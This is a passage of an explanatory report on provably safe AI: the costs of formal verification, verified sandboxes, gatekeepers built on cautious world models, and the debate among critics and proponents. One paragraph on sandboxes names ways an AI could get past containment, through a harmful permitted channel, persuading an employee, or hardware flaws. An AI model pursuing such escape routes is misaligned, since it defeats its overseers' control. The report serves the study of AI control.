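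AI companies may have less reason to accept the slowdown from verification, because a disaster would mostly hurt other people. Kleppmann made the same point about ordinary software bugs. Regulation can change the incentive. The rules for aircraft controls, for example, make CompCert attractive even though GCC can produce faster code.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the law to require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine. Companies under the same law could not undercut one another by skipping the proof. But governments compete too, and Ammann's assessment suggests that they are unlikely to agree on such a law soon.

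Whether verification makes a system slower or less capable depends on the field. Verified kernels and compilers have often been slower than their best rivals and have lacked features such as multicore support or loop optimisations. Verified cryptography is often faster than its rivals, and its users give up very little.

Runtime overhead is therefore a weak basis for the argument. The labour verification requires is a better one, at least for work done before 2026. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) admits that formal methods never became standard in industry and says the time and expertise they require are a key problem. Reduced scope may matter most to buyers, since a company can pay for a proof once, but its customers will keep noticing if the product does less.

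Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost for each new AI system to fall once developers have good specifications and tools to reuse. This happened with Intel's arithmetic, because each new chip needed much the same theorems. It happened less with seL4, because changes to the code kept breaking proofs. A gatekeeper might be more like Intel's case because it checks actions, so a developer could replace the network behind it without starting again. The developer would still have to update the world model whenever the relevant part of the world changed.

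Whether provably safe AI would have similar drawbacks depends on what people try to prove. A proof could concern the software around an AI, the programs the AI writes, or its effects on the world.

### The software around an AI

An AI service depends on ordinary software, including operating systems, network code and the sandboxes that restrict what an agent's programs can reach. People have already verified software of these kinds, so the historical costs apply almost unchanged. SeKVM, for example, slows most applications by less than 10%.

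The whole service would usually slow down less than the sandbox. If the sandbox uses 2% of the running time and a verified version takes twice as long, the formula from the first section gives 1 + 0.02 × (2 − 1) = 1.02, a slowdown of 2% for the service. Even a tenfold slowdown of the sandbox, like that of KSOS, would slow the service by only 18%.

Most of the remaining time is spent on arithmetic with the network's weights. If the proof also had to cover that code, the method of verification would matter more, because CompCert performs worst on this kind of repetitive numerical work. Developers could avoid that slowdown by verifying finished machine code, as Amazon's engineers do with cryptography. But none of the verified systems described so far ran on AI chips, so the slowdown from verification on those chips has not been measured.

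Verified software can resist determined attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, built verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break it. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as one of ARIA's first demonstrations.

A verified sandbox could stop an AI from escaping through a bug in the sandbox's code, but not from giving harmful advice through a permitted channel or persuading an employee to let it out. Attackers can also exploit hardware behavior that the proof's model omits, as in the Spectre attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have already hacked some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

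### Programs that an AI writes

For programs that an AI writes, the main historical burden is the labour of writing specifications and proofs. Tegmark describes a 2025 test in which AI had to write both a program and its proof from only a specification. It succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing programs correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI agents have since written most of the proof for xv6, a far larger job than a typical benchmark task.

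Most of the remaining work is in the specifications. AI-written verified programs could soon compete with unverified ones on price as well as speed where a public standard provides the specification, as for compression or encryption.

Tegmark's plan to replace networks also risks a loss of accuracy that has no precedent in earlier projects. Earlier teams started with tasks that people already knew how to program, whereas Tegmark wants programs for tasks that only networks do well. Suppose a network translates 950 out of 1,000 sentences well, and the program extracted from it manages 700. Even if the program came with a proof that it never contacts the internet or reads outside its memory, customers would notice the 250 additional bad translations, and many would keep using the network.

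In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, expects this outcome and doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. If companies keep using networks for those tasks, someone still has to deal with the networks' risks.

Tegmark's conjecture, if correct, would weaken this objection, because the gap between 950 and 700 would narrow as networks became more intelligent. AI's rapid improvement at programming makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't test it, because an AI may become better at writing known kinds of program without becoming better at explaining how it recognises a face. A direct test would extract programs from a series of increasingly capable networks and measure how much of each network's performance its extracted program retained.

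Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that limiting AI to tools would not last, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that out automatically. Omohundro's answer is to put the checks on the machines that carry out actions, so that it matters less whether a request comes from a tool or an agent. The plan then depends on how many dangerous machines have such checks.

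### An AI's effects on the world

A proof about an AI's effects needs a model of whatever the AI can affect, which may include people, markets and living cells. Earlier verified systems had much simpler surroundings. FSCQ's proof needed a model of a disk that might lose power, and CompCert's needed one of a processor. The resources those systems took are a poor guide to what a proof about people would take.

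Dalrymple and colleagues deal with uncertainty by making the world model cautious. The model includes a range of things a person might do, rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier must show that the AI's action is safe for all of them. This makes the AI less capable, because the gatekeeper blocks some safe actions that it can't prove are safe.

Take an AI that schedules electricity for factories over a power line. The line overheats above 100 megawatts (MW), and nearby homes use the same line. In reality the homes always draw between 20 and 30 MW. Nobody knows this for certain, so the world model allows anything from 10 to 45 MW. If L is the factories' load in megawatts, then

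- L is actually safe if L + 30 ≤ 100, so up to 70 MW;
- L is provably safe if L + 45 ≤ 100, so up to 55 MW.

The gatekeeper rejects every load between 55 and 70 MW, although all of them are safe. The operator therefore loses 15 of the 70 MW it could sell, or 21%. A competitor that trusts its own forecasts and has no gatekeeper can sell all 70 MW, which is 27% more. Better hardware would not remove this difference, which can exist even when both companies' computers are equally fast.

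A narrower model recovers some of the loss, but only if its assumptions are true. If engineers assume that homes never draw more than 25 MW, the gatekeeper will approve 75 MW for the factories. If the homes then draw 30 MW, the line carries 105 MW and overheats, even though the proof was valid.

Another way to recover capacity is to add a simple backup controller. In a design called black-box simplex, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next few actions. Suppose the backup can disconnect 15 MW of factory load before the line overheats. The AI can then schedule 70 MW, because even if the homes draw 45 MW, the backup can cut the total from 115 to 100 MW in time. This works for a power line because disconnecting a factory is quick and reversible, but it would not help with an AI that releases a virus or publishes a secret.

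Errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action plan of n steps that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this guarantees a probability of only about 37%. A 99% guarantee would require the model to be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. A developer can shorten the plan and recheck more often, but some decisions, such as building a dam, have effects that last for decades.

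Existing systems show the same trade-off between provability and usefulness on a small scale. Linux's eBPF verifier, a basic safety check, rejects some harmless programs, and image classifiers trained to be provably robust are less accurate. Neither case shows how much usefulness an AI would lose if it had to prove its actions safe for people. The loss could be small for an AI running a power grid, which engineers can model well, and nearly total for one holding open-ended conversations.

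### Can anyone build the world model?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson set out several objections to proofs about AI's effects. The most basic is that a proof applies to symbols, and someone has to show that the symbols match the world. NASA's engineers verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. Despite huge investment in self-driving cars, no maker can prove that its car won't crash.

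Safety proofs are even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for designing biochemicals should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson argued that a proof about a new virus would require simulating its effects on a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

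Even a perfect model would need data about its starting point. Dickson points out that mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being precise. In the power-line example, the verifier needed an upper limit on the power the homes would draw, but not the state of every appliance. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, so there is no need to simulate a body. Ammann accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

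This answers the demand for complete simulations, but a sound model still has to include every route to harm. A virus that destroys crops could cause a famine without entering a human cell. Adding a rule for each such route would make the model safer but would also block more useful research. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach only moves the problem, since developers then have to convince everyone that the world model is accurate. Ammann responds that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people examine them.

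Omohundro defends a more modest plan for DNA synthesis, in which a safety board would approve a list of sequences and a verified machine would refuse to make anything else. The specification is simple enough for existing methods because the machine only has to compare each request with the list. Most of the burden shifts to researchers, who would have to wait for approval for each new sequence. This guarantee is much narrower than the one the 2023 paper seemed to offer, but much more believable.

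Dickson points out that a buyer of such a machine may have a valid proof about its design but no way of knowing that the physical machine matches that design. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to link the machine to the design. Chip makers face a milder version of this problem, and still test chips for manufacturing defects after verifying the design.

Ammann and the critics agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Ammann recommends gatekeepers for power grids, supply chains and similar systems, but does not consider them a promising way to make chatbots safe, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support using proofs for ordinary software. The two sides disagree mainly about how far good world models can extend beyond engineering, and whether that can happen soon enough to matter.

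### Which results from 2026 matter here

Some of these ideas have been demonstrated since critics complained in 2024 and early 2025 that none had been. The proofs for xv6, Signal and 123 libraries show that AI can verify substantial existing software, which makes it much more realistic to verify the software around an AI and to ask AI for verified programs. Keel, the verified checker for Linux, shows that checking proofs from an untrusted source can be fast, which matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

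These results also count against part of Dickson's forecast. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would not greatly help the approach as a whole before superintelligence, if ever. Proofs turned out to be a large part of the work of verifying software, and AI has already sharply reduced the effort they take.

The same results give little support to proofs about people or biology. Even the official processor model used for xv6 contained an error. But errors in a processor model are relatively easy to find and correct, because the processor has a published manual and behaves the same way each time. A model of how people respond to an AI would have no manual to check against, and people might change their behaviour once the AI was in use.

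Two experts almost missed a flaw in the xv6 project's theorem about crashes, and safety specifications could have similar flaws. A specification of "harm to people" would be longer and vaguer than that theorem, and there might be no safe way to discover what it had left out.

Results from neural network verification support Hatfield-Dodds's view that the weights of large models are too complex to reason about. The networks in the 2026 verification competition were tiny compared with a leading language model. This is a serious problem for verifying a language model directly, but it matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks the model's actions and can ignore its weights.

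The speed of verified cryptography has almost no bearing on whether a gatekeeper for the physical world would be competitive. A better test would be to run one on a real power grid or supply chain and measure how many safe actions it refused, how much money those refusals cost, and how often the real system did something the world model didn't account for. ARIA's programme is less likely to produce such figures before it ends in 2027 because ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications.
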